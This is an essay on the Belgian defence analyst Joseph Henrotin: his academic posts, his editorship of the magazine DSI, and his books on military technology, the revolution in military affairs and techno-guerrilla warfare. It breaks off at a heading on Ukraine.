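# Joseph Henrotin: Belgian defence analyst and editor-in-chief of DSI

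## Education, research posts and teaching

Joseph Henrotin, born in 1975, is a Belgian political scientist who writes in French about military strategy and technology. He edits *Défense & Sécurité Internationale* (DSI), a French defence magazine. His field is strategic studies, the academic study of how states and armed groups prepare, threaten and use force for political ends. He is a *stratégiste*, the French term for someone who studies the art of war. Henrotin (2014), in *Techno-guérilla et guerre hybride*, distinguished the *stratégiste* from the *stratège*, who produces that art by leading armies.

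Strategic studies has not been an easy field to make a living in. Henrotin was a student in the years after the Cold War, when research on security and peace replaced much of the field in France and elsewhere, though military history fared fairly well. *Pour des War Studies en France* attributes the decline to the mood of the time, when the victory of democracy seemed to promise a general peace and war seemed a thing of the past.

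### Studies in Belgium

The first firm date in Henrotin's education is 1998, when, as he recalls in the foreword to the 2014 book, he was a young international relations student starting the last year of his *licence*. This was the final degree of a Belgian university course before the country adopted bachelor's and master's degrees. He does not name the university. His final-year dissertation was about theorists of non-offensive defence, and some Belgian officers were interested enough to help him test its ideas in a war simulation.

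Henrotin wrote that when he was a student in the 1990s, people in strategic studies tended to separate "regional studies" from theory, which they considered more general. By 2014 he saw the two drawing together. He himself moved towards theory. The author note in his first book in English, *Art of War in the Network Age* (Henrotin, 2016), lists his specialities as strategic theory and how armed forces adopt new technologies, and mentions no region.

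Henrotin went to work after his *licence*, and by his own account he hardly thought about the subject of his dissertation until the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. In 2008 Laurent Henninger, a historian of military revolutions, invited him to two seminars, one at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales, a graduate school in Paris, and one at the Château de Vincennes. Henrotin describes the 2014 book as a late and imperfect answer to a question Henninger raised there.

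Henrotin also graduated from the hotel school at Libramont, in the Belgian Ardennes, according to the author note in *La pensée stratégique de John Boyd* (Henrotin, 2019). The note doesn't give a date.

### The doctorate

Henrotin holds a doctorate in political science from the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), according to the 2019 author note. An earlier note, in Henrotin (2017), *Les mutations du renseignement militaire*, mentions the doctorate but not the university. He must have earned the degree between 1998, when he was still studying for his *licence*, and January 2017, when that study appeared. Neither note gives the thesis title, the year of its defence or the supervisor's name, and all three remain unknown.

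Henrotin's *L'airpower au 21e siècle* (2005), published by the Brussels law and academic publisher Bruylant, is a 583-page book on air strategy with nearly forty pages of bibliography. It was the first volume in the series of the Réseau multidisciplinaire d'études stratégiques (RMES), a strategic studies network. He then wrote for the network's journal, *Les Cahiers du RMES*, including an article on technology and asymmetric war in summer 2007 and another on French debates about military adaptation a year later. His author notes do not indicate that any of his long books from this period is a version of his thesis.

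### CAPRI and the ISC

By September 2016 Henrotin had posts at two research bodies in Paris, CAPRI and the ISC, and he still had both in October 2019. The French notes give his title as *chargé de recherche*, roughly a research fellow. His role as a researcher at both bodies is well attested, but the notes do not show when either appointment began, whether it was salaried, or how he divided his time.

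CAPRI is the Centre d'analyse et de prévision des risques internationaux (centre for analysing and forecasting international risks). It was active by 2012, when André Dumoulin listed it as his research unit for *La dissuasion. Histoire du nucléaire militaire français* (Dumoulin, 2012), a complete issue of the periodical *Histoire & Stratégie* on the history of French nuclear weapons. Henrotin's *Mars et Vulcain*, on technology and the art of war, was the same periodical's issue for October to December 2012. Two issues are limited evidence, but they suggest that the centre's researchers wrote about strategy at some length for readers both inside and outside the university.

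More is known about the ISC because it publishes. In 2003 it published *La révolution dans les affaires militaires* (Balzacq, Colson and De Nève, 2003) with the École pratique des hautes études and the publisher Economica. The book is about the revolution in military affairs, the idea that information technology and precision weapons change the way wars are fought. Henrotin has spent much of his career arguing with that idea. The ISC's website also has reading lists for students of strategy, sorted by country and theme. One list, *II) Systèmes d'armes/de force*, covers weapons and force systems and includes two of Henrotin's books.

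The initials ISC have two expansions. The books of 2003, 2009 and 2011 list the publisher as the Institut de stratégie *comparée* (institute of comparative strategy). The note to Henrotin's 2016 English book uses Institut de stratégie *et des conflits* (institute of strategy and conflicts). The January 2017 note returns to *comparée*, and *conflits* appears again in October 2019.

This is most likely one institute that changed its name between 2011 and 2016. The initials, city and field are always the same, and Henrotin never lists two ISCs together, as he would have had reason to do if he had belonged to both. If the name did change, the 2017 note repeated the old one, which easily happens when publishers reuse an author's biography. But the institute's reading lists use only the initials, and without a dated announcement from the institute, the renaming remains an inference.

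### The debt to Hervé Coutau-Bégarie

Henrotin dedicated *Techno-guérilla et guerre hybride* "to Hervé Coutau-Bégarie, my master", and to those who try to think about the probable war and those who will have to face it. Coutau-Bégarie, a French theorist of strategy, had died two years earlier, in 2012. In the foreword, Henrotin also lists him among the researchers whose conversation had helped with the book.

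Coutau-Bégarie taught at the Collège interarmées de défense, the joint staff college of the French armed forces. In 2009 the college and the ISC published his courses there as *Conférences de stratégie* (Coutau-Bégarie, 2009). His main work is a general treatise, *Traité de stratégie*, which is meant to cover strategy in all its dimensions. The seventh edition (Coutau-Bégarie, 2011) has 1,200 pages, including almost 120 of bibliography. The ISC and Economica published it in the Bibliothèque stratégique series, where Henrotin's book on naval strategy appeared the same year.

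Coutau-Bégarie taught in Paris, while Henrotin took his doctorate in Brussels, and no evidence connects Coutau-Bégarie to the thesis, so "master" should not be read as "supervisor". His influence is easier to see in how Henrotin argues, as two of Henrotin's later studies show.

The 2017 study is about military intelligence, and Henrotin wrote it for the Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri), a Paris think tank. One of the things he wanted to explain was why the French armed forces had long distrusted intelligence work. He drew on an article that Coutau-Bégarie had published in 1999 in the journal *Stratégique*, and set out two schools of thought:

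- In the "school of possibilities", which suited French habits, the commander imagines what the enemy could do and arranges his own forces to meet it.
- In the "school of intentions", stronger in Britain and the United States, the commander builds a plan only on detailed information about the enemy's forces and doctrine, and so depends far more on intelligence officers.

Henrotin then applied the distinction to recent history. The French approach was workable while France faced a known enemy on a known front. It broke down in the 1990s, when French troops went to the Balkans, the Middle East and Africa, where no commander could know the adversary well enough to imagine his options. Henrotin sees this as part of the reason France set up a joint military intelligence directorate only in 1991, thirty years after the United States created its Defense Intelligence Agency. He acknowledges other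 causes, such as the smaller number of French operations abroad and the moral stain that the Dreyfus affair and torture in Algeria had left on the intelligence profession.

The 2019 study is about John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military thinker known for the "OODA loop", a model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd had started from engineering, with equations that compared how well fighter aircraft kept and regained energy in a turning fight. Henrotin argued that Boyd did not want to turn war into a science, though a reader could easily get that impression from his equations. Paraphrasing Coutau-Bégarie, Henrotin described strategy as "an art supported by a science". On this view, Boyd's equations set the limits within which strategists practise the art.

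Henrotin used the *Traité* again when assessing Boyd's criticism of the US Army. Boyd had complained that the army clung to attrition, wearing down the enemy through losses, when it should have been manoeuvring to confuse him. Henrotin agreed in principle, but argued that armies on land need heavy supplies and that the rate of losses still matters when two forces meet head-on, however clever the plan. Citing Coutau-Bégarie, he suggested that the opposite of manoeuvre in Boyd's sense is shock rather than attrition, which would allow a force to manoeuvre and wear the enemy down at the same time.

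In both studies Henrotin took a distinction from the general theory of his teacher, Coutau-Bégarie, and used it to clarify a case that Coutau-Bégarie's readers might not have had in mind. This is a fairly traditional way to do strategic theory, and it helps explain why Henrotin, who writes so much about new weapons, cites so many old books.

### Teaching officers

Henrotin's recorded teaching is mostly at military colleges. In January 2017 he was teaching at the war colleges of Brussels and Yaoundé, the capital of Cameroon, and contributing to several other civilian and military courses. The 2019 note adds the École supérieure de guerre in Paris and names the other two as the École supérieure internationale de guerre in Yaoundé and the Institut royal supérieur de défense in Brussels. It uses the verb *intervient*, which French institutions commonly use for visiting lecturers, where the 2017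 note used *enseigne* ("teaches"), so he probably came in to give lectures or short courses. Neither note gives his subjects or hours.

Yaoundé is the only college where some record of Henrotin's classes survives. In his 2014 foreword, he thanks three intakes of officers at the college, formerly the Collège supérieur interarmées de défense, but does not say whether they were consecutive. He had therefore taught there for some time before the book appeared. If the college takes one class a year, he began teaching there in about 2011 or earlier.

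In his book about irregular fighters who acquire modern weapons, Henrotin thanks the officers he taught. He writes that a number of them understood very quickly what he was talking about. Some still carried wounds from clashes with groups whose firepower had kept growing. Henrotin had first encountered the problem in a computer simulation of an invasion of Poland, and these students could tell him whether it looked like that on the ground. He does not record which of his ideas they changed, if any, and he takes responsibility for the book's remaining faults.

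### Lyon, and his posts since 2019

The 2019 note lists Henrotin as an associate researcher at the Institut d'études de stratégie et de défense (IESD), a post that does not appear in the earlier notes. The institute belongs to the law faculty of the Université Jean Moulin Lyon 3, which created it in 2018 to bring together lawyers, political scientists, economists, historians and management scholars who work on strategy. Its director was Olivier Zajec, another of the people Henrotin had thanked in 2014. The study of Boyd was the first number in the institute's series on strategic thought.

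Henrotin was a natural choice for the post. The IESD was then applying to the French defence ministry for recognition as a national centre of excellence, with a research programme on how air power, space, nuclear weapons and missile defence depend on one another, and he had been publishing on air power since at least 2005. This associate's post is the only attachment to a civilian university in the three notes, which mention no university chair. His career in small institutes, staff colleges and a magazine is roughly what one would expect in a discipline that universities had neglected, though he may equally have preferred it.

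The latest firm evidence of Henrotin's posts outside DSI is a list from October 2019. It includes research fellow at CAPRI and the ISC, associate researcher in Lyon, and lecturer in Paris, Brussels and Yaoundé. It is not established which of these positions he still held in 2025 and 2026.

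## How DSI works and what he has done as its editor

Henrotin's longest documented affiliation is with *DSI*, a magazine that Areion, a publisher near Aix-en-Provence in southern France, launched in February 2005. The fifth issue, that June, included his four-page article *Les drones volent-t-ils vers une révolution militaire ?* ("Are drones flying towards a military revolution?") (Henrotin, 2005). By January 2017 he was editor-in-chief and had written more than 600 articles, though it isn't known how many of them *DSI* published.

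### The magazine and its publisher

DSI was a monthly until the end of 2015, though Areion published only eleven issues each in 2008 (nos. 33 to 43) and 2009 (nos. 44 to 54). It has come out every two months since 2016, which cut the number of regular issues by nearly half. Areion seems to have kept to the new schedule, since six issues a year from 2016 would bring the count to no. 174 at the end of 2024, and no. 174 is the November and December issue of that year.

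Areion's reasons for publishing the magazine less often are unknown. Readers lost less than it might seem, because every two months Areion also publishes a *hors-série*, a special issue outside the normal numbering, usually on one theme. The cover dates alternate, so someone who buys both gets a new issue about once a month.

There is no reliable figure for DSI's circulation or readership, but some researchers who work for the French defence ministry read and cite it. The ministry's libraries keep runs of the magazine, one of which starts with the first issue. Antonin Tisseron, a researcher attached to the research centre of the Saint-Cyr officer schools, cited at least four DSI articles in *Robotique et guerres futures* (Tisseron, 2012), a study of military robots that he wrote for the ministry's strategic research institute.

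DSI's publishing director, at least in 2011, was Alexis Bautzmann, a geographer born in 1971. Under French press law, the *directeur de la publication* is legally responsible for what a periodical prints. The *rédacteur en chef*, Henrotin's title, normally decides what goes into an issue and gets people to write it. Bautzmann has also done that job at another Areion title on geopolitics, *Diplomatie, Les grands dossiers* (Areion, 2011). At DSI he left it to Henrotin, who is therefore mostly responsible for the choice of subjects, at least for the years when there is evidence that he held the post.

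The only firm date for Henrotin's editorship is January 2017, when the author note to his study of military intelligence gave his title as editor-in-chief. No dated source shows when Areion appointed him. He may have had the job from early on, or he may have been a frequent contributor for a decade first. The 2010 special issue on robotics opens with an article by him. Editors often take that place themselves, but a magazine might equally give it to a regular writer who knew the subject. No source confirms that he was still editor in late 2026, though there is no evidence that he has left.

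### "Scientific control" by CAPRI

In June 2011 Areion published the only issue of a supplement, *DSI, Dossiers et documents* (Areion, 2011). In a note in that issue, Areion stated that DSI appears "sous le contrôle scientifique" ("under the scientific control") of CAPRI, the risk-analysis centre where Henrotin has been a researcher.

The note names no reviewers and sets out no procedure, so it does not establish that the magazine used peer review, in which outside specialists read an article before the editor accepts it, though it sounds that way to an academic reader. One can safely conclude only that a research centre let the magazine use its name and accepted some responsibility for the quality of the contents.

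That supervision may not have been fully independent. If the 2011 arrangement was still in force when Henrotin held both posts, he belonged to the body that was supposed to check his magazine. This is not very surprising in a field as small as French strategic studies, and it doesn't make the articles bad. But it means that "scientific control" gives readers little extra reason to trust a particular article, so they have to judge it by its author and evidence.

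### Regular issues and hors-séries

A regular issue of DSI covers a mix of subjects in short articles. Tisseron used two by serving officers, each four pages long. In April 2010 Major Frédéric Fayeaux wrote about robots in the Afghan war in "Terminator versus talibans". In March 2011 Major Christophe Fontaine argued for investment in communications satellites for drones. Tisseron cited his report that France guided its Harfang drones in Afghanistan through a rented civilian satellite, which it shared with large international media companies. Officers like these can describe practical problems that a civilian researcher might never hear about.

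The *hors-série* (special issue) has its own numbering and is closer to a short edited book. Areion's first special issues, from 2006 onwards, were irregular. No. 2 came out in autumn 2007 and no. 4 more than a year later, but by 2010 they came out every two months. The format was also stable. The 2010 robotics issue and a 2013 cyberdefence issue each have 98 pages and 24 items, or about four pages per item.

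The cyberdefence issue, *Au coeur de la cyberdéfense* (Ventre, Hubac and colleagues, 2013), is a good example of how the editors divide up a theme. The first part, on the threat, includes one article on what the various "cyber" terms cover and another on how likely a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" was in the short term. The second part is about responses, including law, ethics, French doctrine, the Chinese and Russian approaches, and how armed forces can keep working after an attack damages their networks.

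One article in that issue discusses whether cyber conflict amounts to a revolution in military affairs, and another whether cyberwar is the latest form of the "technological temptation". Henrotin had asked much the same question about drones in 2005, and the robotics issue raised it about robots. DSI covers new weapons enthusiastically and in great detail, but for years it also published people who doubted that any of them would transform war.

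### The robotics issue of 2010

By 2010 military robots were no longer a speciality. When the US Army's V Corps entered Iraq in 2003, it had one drone and no ground robots, according to Tisseron, and five years later there were 12,000 ground robots in the country. Most scouted or dealt with bombs. Armed drones were spreading too, after the CIA used a Predator to kill a wanted man in Yemen in 2002.

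DSI's tenth *hors-série*, dated February–March 2010, was titled *Robotique militaire* (Henrotin, Hanon and colleagues, 2010). The cover said that "the revolution is on the march", from the "ISR system" (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) to the "robot tueur" (killer robot). Twenty-one authors wrote the 24 items, which fall into three equal parts.

Henrotin opened the first part, on general issues, with an introduction to the basics, "Quelques élémentaires de la robotique militaire". Jean-Paul Hanon then wrote about what robots would mean for war and the international system, and B. Pikeroen about the technology of autonomous systems. Christian Malis asked whether robots promised a new revolution in military affairs. Writers linked to Saint-Cyr covered the philosophical and legal questions. Henri Hude asked whether one can fight anything but total war with robots, and Ronan Doaré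 and Ph. Frin wrote about the law. Hude and Doaré later edited *Les Robots au coeur du champ de bataille* (Doaré and Hude, 2011), a 214-page volume from two conferences on the same ethical and legal questions. The first conference took place in June 2010, some months after the special issue had given DSI's readers a much shorter version of the debate.

Tisseron reports that Colonel Michel Goya, another contributor to this part, warned of a "lock in" effect in how armies decide what a new machine is for. Because the first successful ground robots cleared explosives, soldiers came to think of robots as machines for that job. Goya wanted them to imagine other uses, each of which would suggest more.

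The second part is about France. Philippe Langloit asked whether the country was behind in robotics, and A. Godin described the plans of the DGA, the state arms procurement agency. Five of the eight articles are about companies or their products: Thales, EADS and its planned Talarion drone, Sagem, ECA and Bertin. These are useful for learning what French industry could build in 2010, but they also make parts of DSI look more like a trade magazine than a journal of strategy.

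The third part covers developments abroad. P. W. Singer, the American author of *Wired for War*, a well-known book on military robots, wrote about irregular fighters improvising their own robots. A. de Neve examined American programmes. Olivier Zajec, who would later direct the institute in Lyon where Henrotin became an associate, covered the spread of robots around the world. Langloit added articles on Europe and on Israeli experience. He wrote four of the 24 items, Jean-Jacques Mercier three and Henrotin two, which suggests that *Défense et sécurité internationale* relied on a small core of regular authors and called in a wider circle of officers and academics for their expertise.

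### What Henrotin made of robots

In his second article in the issue, which is three pages long, Henrotin considers whether robotics has a role in counter-insurgency, the effort to defeat an armed movement that lives among the population. Tisseron quotes a line in which Henrotin describes the thinking behind American and Israeli doctrine, that one must "see, understand and act more rapidly than the adversary" to keep him in permanent shock.

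Tisseron used the line to explain why armies wanted robots. He argued that Western forces were shrinking, yet had to control larger areas than before and do it faster. Machines that watch and report could make up for the missing soldiers and speed up the whole operation. Henrotin was describing the requirements of American and Israeli doctrine, and the line does not show whether he thought robots could meet them.

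There were good reasons for doubt in the case he had chosen, because the outcome of an insurgency depends largely on whom the population trusts, and a force can be very quick without being trusted. Fayeaux's article appeared in DSI two months later, and Tisseron cites it for the objection that robots weaken the credibility of Western societies and their capacity to endure a war. On this view, Afghans who saw foreign armies send machines would conclude that those armies could not protect them. Tisseron was only partly persuaded. He replied that Afghans already suspected Western armies of being unwilling to lose soldiers, with or without robots, and that Taliban propaganda encouraged the suspicion. Robots might also help an army gain a military advantage, which would make it easier to stabilise an area afterwards. The objection seems stronger against robots that replace patrols than against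 robots that defuse bombs, since few villagers would resent bomb disposal.

Henrotin's 2017 study of military intelligence is the best evidence of how he reasons about seeing and understanding. He was writing about intelligence in general, but his argument applies to drones, which armies have mostly used as flying sensors. Henrotin described intelligence as a cycle of four essential steps. Someone decides what they need to know, others collect information, analysts compare and interpret it, and the result goes to a commander who can act on it. Drones mainly improve collection, so an army that buys many drones but adds few analysts may see much more while understanding only a little more.

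He also doubted that better collection leads to certainty. It can bring an intelligence service closer, but answering one question about an enemy tends to raise others. A very good source can also become a weakness. During the Second World War the Allies gained an enormous advantage from reading German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine, but they failed to foresee the 1944 Ardennes offensive, which the Germans prepared using other means of communication.

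Henrotin drew a similar lesson from the two decades before 2017. Planners in the 1990s had expected technology to make the battlefield transparent, but Western armies then met complex opponents who were closely mixed into their surroundings. He concluded that the future of military intelligence would depend more than ever on the people and money governments gave it. He is similarly cautious about technology throughout his books. This makes an enthusiastic answer to his 2005 question unlikely, though it doesn't prove that he gave a sceptical one.

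The cover of the 2010 issue announced that a revolution was under way, which looked premature for a while. The US Army had cancelled its Future Combat Systems programme in June 2009, along with several planned robots, including a drone for brigades and a vehicle to carry loads. In January 2011 it also dropped a small drone for platoons. By Tisseron's account, the robots that remained were mostly small, unarmed ones for looking into buildings, caves and tunnels. The war in Ukraine has made the cover's claim look much more justified. Langloit's question about French backwardness also remains relevant. In *La guerre des drones*, a committee of the French Senate called for an urgent national effort on drones. It noted that it had recommended cheap, expendable models almost five years earlier, a few months before the war in Ukraine began.

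### Drones, autonomous weapons and AI since 2022

Henrotin's views on drones, autonomous weapons and AI since 2022 are much harder to establish. No article, editorial or interview by him on these subjects from this period has surfaced, nor has any criticism of his position or reply from him. He is unlikely to have ignored drones, though, since he was writing about them in DSI's fifth issue and the magazine was still appearing in late 2024, nearly three years into the full-scale war in Ukraine.

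## His books on military technology and techno-guerrilla

Henrotin's books show his views on military technology better than his magazine articles do. Between 2008 and 2017, he examined why the richest armies expect so much of technology and what weaker opponents can do with a little of it.

### The revolution in military affairs and Transformation

Writers on strategy began to talk about a revolution in military affairs (RMA) in 1992, the year after the United States and its allies drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Henrotin set out their reasoning in his 2017 study of military intelligence. The revolution was based on precision weapons, stealth, and equipment for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. An army would network many kinds of sensors, find the enemy's forces and destroy each target as it appeared. The model was air combat, where crews detect a target, pass on its position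 and attack it very quickly. Supporters hoped the United States would eventually detect 90 per cent of an enemy's military equipment.

These ideas led to Transformation, the official programme in the United States from 2001 and in NATO from 2002. It made armies depend heavily on sensors, because advanced equipment was so expensive that they could afford fewer units to watch the ground.

In his 2014 book, Henrotin points out that much of the promised equipment never arrived. The Americans cancelled their Crusader howitzer and Comanche helicopter, and bought only 187 F-22 fighters, whose development had begun in the early 1980s. Most of the equipment used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was designed in the 1970s. When Russia fought Georgia in 2008, its general at the front had to use a journalist's satellite phone to reach his superiors. Henrotin complains that people had come to equate "regular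 war", a fight between the armies of states, with high-tech war, which few armies have ever fought.

### Military and political victory

*La technologie militaire en question* (2008, second edition 2013) is a 300-page book about the American case. Dumoulin (2010) reviewed it in *Études internationales* and found a warning throughout the book against overestimating what technology can do.

Henrotin starts from the idea that states fight for political ends, and that a weapon is a means to those ends with no purpose apart from the people who use it. In the United States, though, technological superiority has become part of the strategic culture and even a source of nationalism. Planners then tend to see every problem as one that better equipment could solve, and technology replaces strategy. But good equipment mostly improves tactics, such as finding and hitting the enemy. An army that concentrates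 on tactics may win its battles and mistake military victory for political victory. Its enemies have good reason to avoid such battles and turn to decoys, terrorism, propaganda, hacking or guerrilla methods. Dumoulin stresses that Henrotin does not oppose technology as such.

Henrotin's later work adds detail on two of the main examples, Iraq and Kosovo. He writes that American leaders expected a short war in Iraq in 2003 because they thought they could make the Iraqi army submit, and that they gave little thought to how their opponents might reorganise. The invasion removed the regime without settling who would hold power afterwards, and the Americans soon faced an insurgency.

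Serbian tanks were priority targets in NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, but Henrotin notes that the alliance destroyed only 14 of them and that the Serbs' skilful use of decoys greatly reduced the effect of the strikes. Serbia still withdrew from Kosovo, so NATO got its immediate political result despite its limited success against the tanks. Foreign troops were still there more than ten years later. Henrotin compares this with Germany after 1945, where the Allies still had to feed the country, try war criminals and rebuild a state, and he does not treat it as a failure. He objects to the belief that nothing remains to be done after a surrender.

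Dumoulin called the book a reference work in French and recommended it to academics, diplomats and soldiers, though he warned that readers need some command of the technical vocabulary. By 2012 he belonged to CAPRI, Henrotin's research centre, so the praise may come from a close colleague.

He regretted that nuclear weapons did not get their own chapter, though he acknowledged that Henrotin discussed them in several others. The omission matters for the argument because nuclear weapons are the best candidate for a technology that changed what armed force is for, since a nuclear power wants above all to avoid battle. Henrotin mentions this view in the introduction to his 2014 book, along with Laurent Henninger's doubts about it, but quickly moves on to the ways war has stayed the same.

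### Why more sensors do not remove uncertainty

Henrotin published *The Art of War in the Network Age* in 2016 and the French edition, *L'art de la guerre à l'âge des réseaux* (Henrotin, 2017), soon afterwards. By then the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq seemed to have ended the revolution in military affairs (RMA). Henrotin thought it had survived in American plans for fighting states that can keep an enemy's forces at a distance, and in work on robots, autonomous weapons and "augmented" soldiers.

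Henrotin also traced the revolution in military affairs (RMA) back well before 1992. In the 1950s and 1960s, air forces and navies were already combining reports from many sensors, as the American air defence system SAGE did with radar. This is easier at sea and in the sky, which are fairly empty, than on land, which is full of hills, buildings and people. Borrowing a distinction from Henninger, Henrotin calls sea and sky "fluid" spaces and land a "solid" one, and suggests that the whole RMA was an attempt to make the solid fluid. The Vietnam War gave the attempt much of its impetus, because forces there were using methods designed for high-tech regular war against an irregular enemy.

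In *L'art de la guerre à l'âge des réseaux*, Henrotin writes that nobody can ever fully satisfy the desire to master uncertainty. He gives more practical reasons in his 2017 paper on intelligence. A drone's camera can show an ambulance, he writes, but not whether it is carrying wounded people, ammunition or fighters. Militaries can also collect more images than they can analyse. The American Gorgon Stare programme, introduced in 2011, fitted Reaper drones with pods that could film in every direction at once. The pictures soon overloaded the data links, and by 2017 the software for picking out the useful ones had never worked.

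The Serbian decoys suggest that the equipment an army fails to detect is not a random sample, because the enemy chooses what to hide and what to show. This is a possible answer to a supporter of the RMA, who could argue that nobody needs certainty and that an army able to detect 90 per cent of the enemy's equipment would win most of its battles.

Henrotin still wants France to buy more sensors. He complains that 80 per cent of the intelligence used in France's 2011 operation in Libya came from the Americans. He asks only that commanders remember that their equipment may have missed something, and not dismiss a report just because no sensor has picked it up.

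### The Polish simulation and the "non-battle"

*Techno-guérilla et guerre hybride* is about the opponents who have adapted to all this. It goes back to the dissertation Henrotin began in 1998 on theorists of non-offensive defence, who wanted armies that could defend their own country but not attack another. He wondered how their ideas would fare in the age of the revolution in military affairs.

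He tested them by running a Belarusian invasion of Poland on an old German army simulator. He had redesigned the Polish army using the resources the country then had. It consisted of a screen of combat platoons with plenty of anti-tank missiles, mines and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, supported by about twenty combat helicopters. The Polish force took substantial losses but stopped the Belarusian divisions in less than 48 hours, which surprised the people running the test.

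The layout was a "spider and web", which a German study group of researchers and officers had favoured in the 1980s. The web is local units that stay in their own area, wear the attacker down and report where he is going. The spiders are mobile units, some with armour, that move within the web and strike wherever it has caught him.

Henrotin traces this way of thinking to Guy Brossollet, a French army major who wrote *Essai sur la non-bataille* ("Essay on the non-battle") in the 1970s. Brossollet thought that France was too weak to win a decisive tank battle against the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and so should not offer one. He proposed to cover a belt 120 kilometres deep, from Dunkirk to the Swiss border, with small units that he called modules:

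- 2,500 "presence" modules of about fifteen men in jeeps, each with about ten anti-tank missiles and twenty mines. A module would hold some 20 square kilometres, destroy three vehicles or put about ten soldiers out of action, and then withdraw by a route prepared in advance.
- 200 airmobile modules, each with three Gazelle helicopters carrying anti-tank missiles.
- 20 heavy modules, each with 54 tanks and some mechanised infantry, for the open ground.

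If every presence module destroyed three enemy vehicles, the attacker would lose 7,500 before the French tanks engaged. Brossollet wanted to slow the invading army long enough for the government to decide whether to use nuclear weapons; he did not count on annihilating it. He also said the scheme would need half as many soldiers as the existing army and cost no more.

The French army was unenthusiastic, and Brossollet's critics wrongly presented him as an opponent of nuclear deterrence. He had used the phrase "scientific guerrilla" and later regretted it, because people reduced his ideas to it. The word "techno-guerrilla" came from Horst Afheldt, a German civilian researcher who developed the scheme further. Afheldt wanted a defence that the Soviet Union could not mistake for preparations to attack. In his full version, West Germany would have given up its mechanised forces, and even the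 artillery would have stayed in one place. Henrotin finds this immobility worrying. His views are much closer to those of Brossollet, whose scheme kept tanks and with whom he was corresponding by 2011.

One simulation cannot settle whether such an army would work. Henrotin calls the simulator only relatively reliable, and he had designed the side that won. His foreword does not give the number of runs, the size of the two armies or the Polish casualties, so readers cannot tell how much the result depended on the helicopters. It is also hard to simulate whether isolated platoons would keep fighting after heavy losses. Henrotin notes in his book that when the US Army was developing its Bradley infantry vehicle, live firing trials showed how inadequate the computer simulations had been. The Polish result does suggest that the idea was not absurd, and that was probably enough for a student dissertation.

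### Hezbollah in 2006

Much better evidence came eight years later, when the Lebanese movement Hezbollah fought Israel for a month. In September 2006, just after the war, Henrotin asked in a *DSI* article whether a techno-guerrilla force had defeated the world's leading army. In the 2014 book, he writes that Hezbollah clearly matched the European theories, except that it had no helicopters.

Its fighters had built underground combat positions, stocked them with weapons and food, and connected them by tunnels and telephone cables. Cables are safer than radio because an enemy must find them before he can listen in. The fighters also prepared rocket launch sites, which they occupied at the last moment. Some carried modern anti-tank missiles. The Israelis had great difficulty finding the positions, and the fighters moved between them.

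In 2008, Henninger asked Henrotin whether an army may sometimes fight better by refusing the kind of war that the strongest forces impose, and even by "demodernising" itself. Hezbollah, which combined guided missiles with a very old kind of telephone, illustrates the question well. But the more elaborate a group's weapons are, the more it depends on stores and supply bases, which an enemy can look for.

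Hezbollah may have arrived at this approach independently. Henrotin says there is no proof that Brossollet or the German group directly influenced Hezbollah, and that there will be none until someone finds a reference to them in the movement's own writings. He thinks people facing a similar problem with similar weapons reached a similar solution.

Henrotin lists the 2006 war as a victory for Hezbollah, but by the standard of his 2008 book, he should specify which kind of victory he means. The political gain is fairly clear, because the movement survived and strengthened its legitimacy by paying the owners of damaged houses. The military gain is more doubtful, and it did not last. In 2024 Israel, which had had eighteen years to prepare, killed much of Hezbollah's leadership. That would hardly surprise Henrotin, who regards war as a series of adaptations and counter-adaptations.

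### What the two terms mean

Henrotin defines techno-guerrilla as the use of more or less advanced technology in irregular combat, by guerrillas or by a regular army. The term mainly concerns tactics. "Hybrid war", an American term from the 2000s, is broader and also covers politics and information warfare. The Americans were worried about guerrillas who fought more like regular armies. The Europeans of the 1970s had instead wanted regular armies to adopt more guerrilla tactics.

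Henrotin adapted his definition of hybrid war from Frank Hoffman, the American analyst who did most to develop the concept. In 2009 Hoffman described a hybrid threat as an adversary who combines conventional weapons, irregular tactics, terrorism and crime in the same battlespace for political ends. Henrotin replaced "conventional weapons" with "more or less advanced technologies". He argued that an enemy may use cyber-attacks or improvised chemical weapons and will not care whether opponents consider them conventional.

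The change deals with that problem but makes the definition looser, because "more or less advanced" rules out very little. Hoffman's mixture of regular and irregular war has also become a mixture of technology and irregular war, which is hard to tell apart from techno-guerrilla.

Henrotin admitted that the concept of hybrid war was vague, because so many factors can make a force hybrid that a great many would qualify. He also complained that Western armies often turn new ideas into buzzwords. But when Dan Cox, Thomas Bruscino and Alex Ryan objected in 2012 that the concept gave enemies a false mystique and was really about tactics, he called the criticism unfair and pointed to historians who had found hybrid war in every period since antiquity.

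That defence shows that the phenomenon is real but makes the term less useful. If the term covers both Napoleon and the Germanic tribes that destroyed three Roman legions in AD 9, it will not help an officer much in preparing for the next enemy. "Techno-guerrilla" is the better term because the officer at least knows to look for small, dispersed units with guided missiles.

### Where the weapons come from

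Few guerrillas can make guided missiles, so most have to get them from a state, whether or not it agrees to supply them. Henrotin lists twelve cases of hybrid combat, from Finland's Winter War against the Soviet Union to piracy in the Gulf of Aden, and records whether an outside state gave support. He counts three victories, one of them partial: the Afghan mujahideen against the Soviet Union, the Sahrawi army in Western Sahara, and Hezbollah. All three had support from a foreign state. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, who he says had none, lost. Twelve cases he chose himself prove little, especially as several of the conflicts were still going on, but they suggest that such forces rarely win without outside support.

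Some states deliver the weapons. The United States gave the mujahideen anti-aircraft missiles, Eritrea did the same for Islamists in Somalia, and Iran probably supplied Iraqi insurgents with charges that could pierce armoured vehicles. Fighters can also get weapons when a state collapses. The Bosnian Serbs used weapons from the stocks of the Yugoslav army, in which almost all of them had done their military service. Other groups capture what they need from the army they are fighting.

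Yugoslavia is an awkward example for theorists of non-offensive defence. They had admired its armed population as a model for defending a country without threatening its neighbours, but after 1991 the population's weapons helped make the country's civil wars worse. In the network book, Henrotin titled a section of his discussion of techno-guerrillas "The state incubator". Techno-guerrillas' dependence on states also qualifies his view that armed groups adapt faster than states because they have less bureaucracy. They may learn faster, but a supplier can often decide what equipment they have.

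### The test in Ukraine

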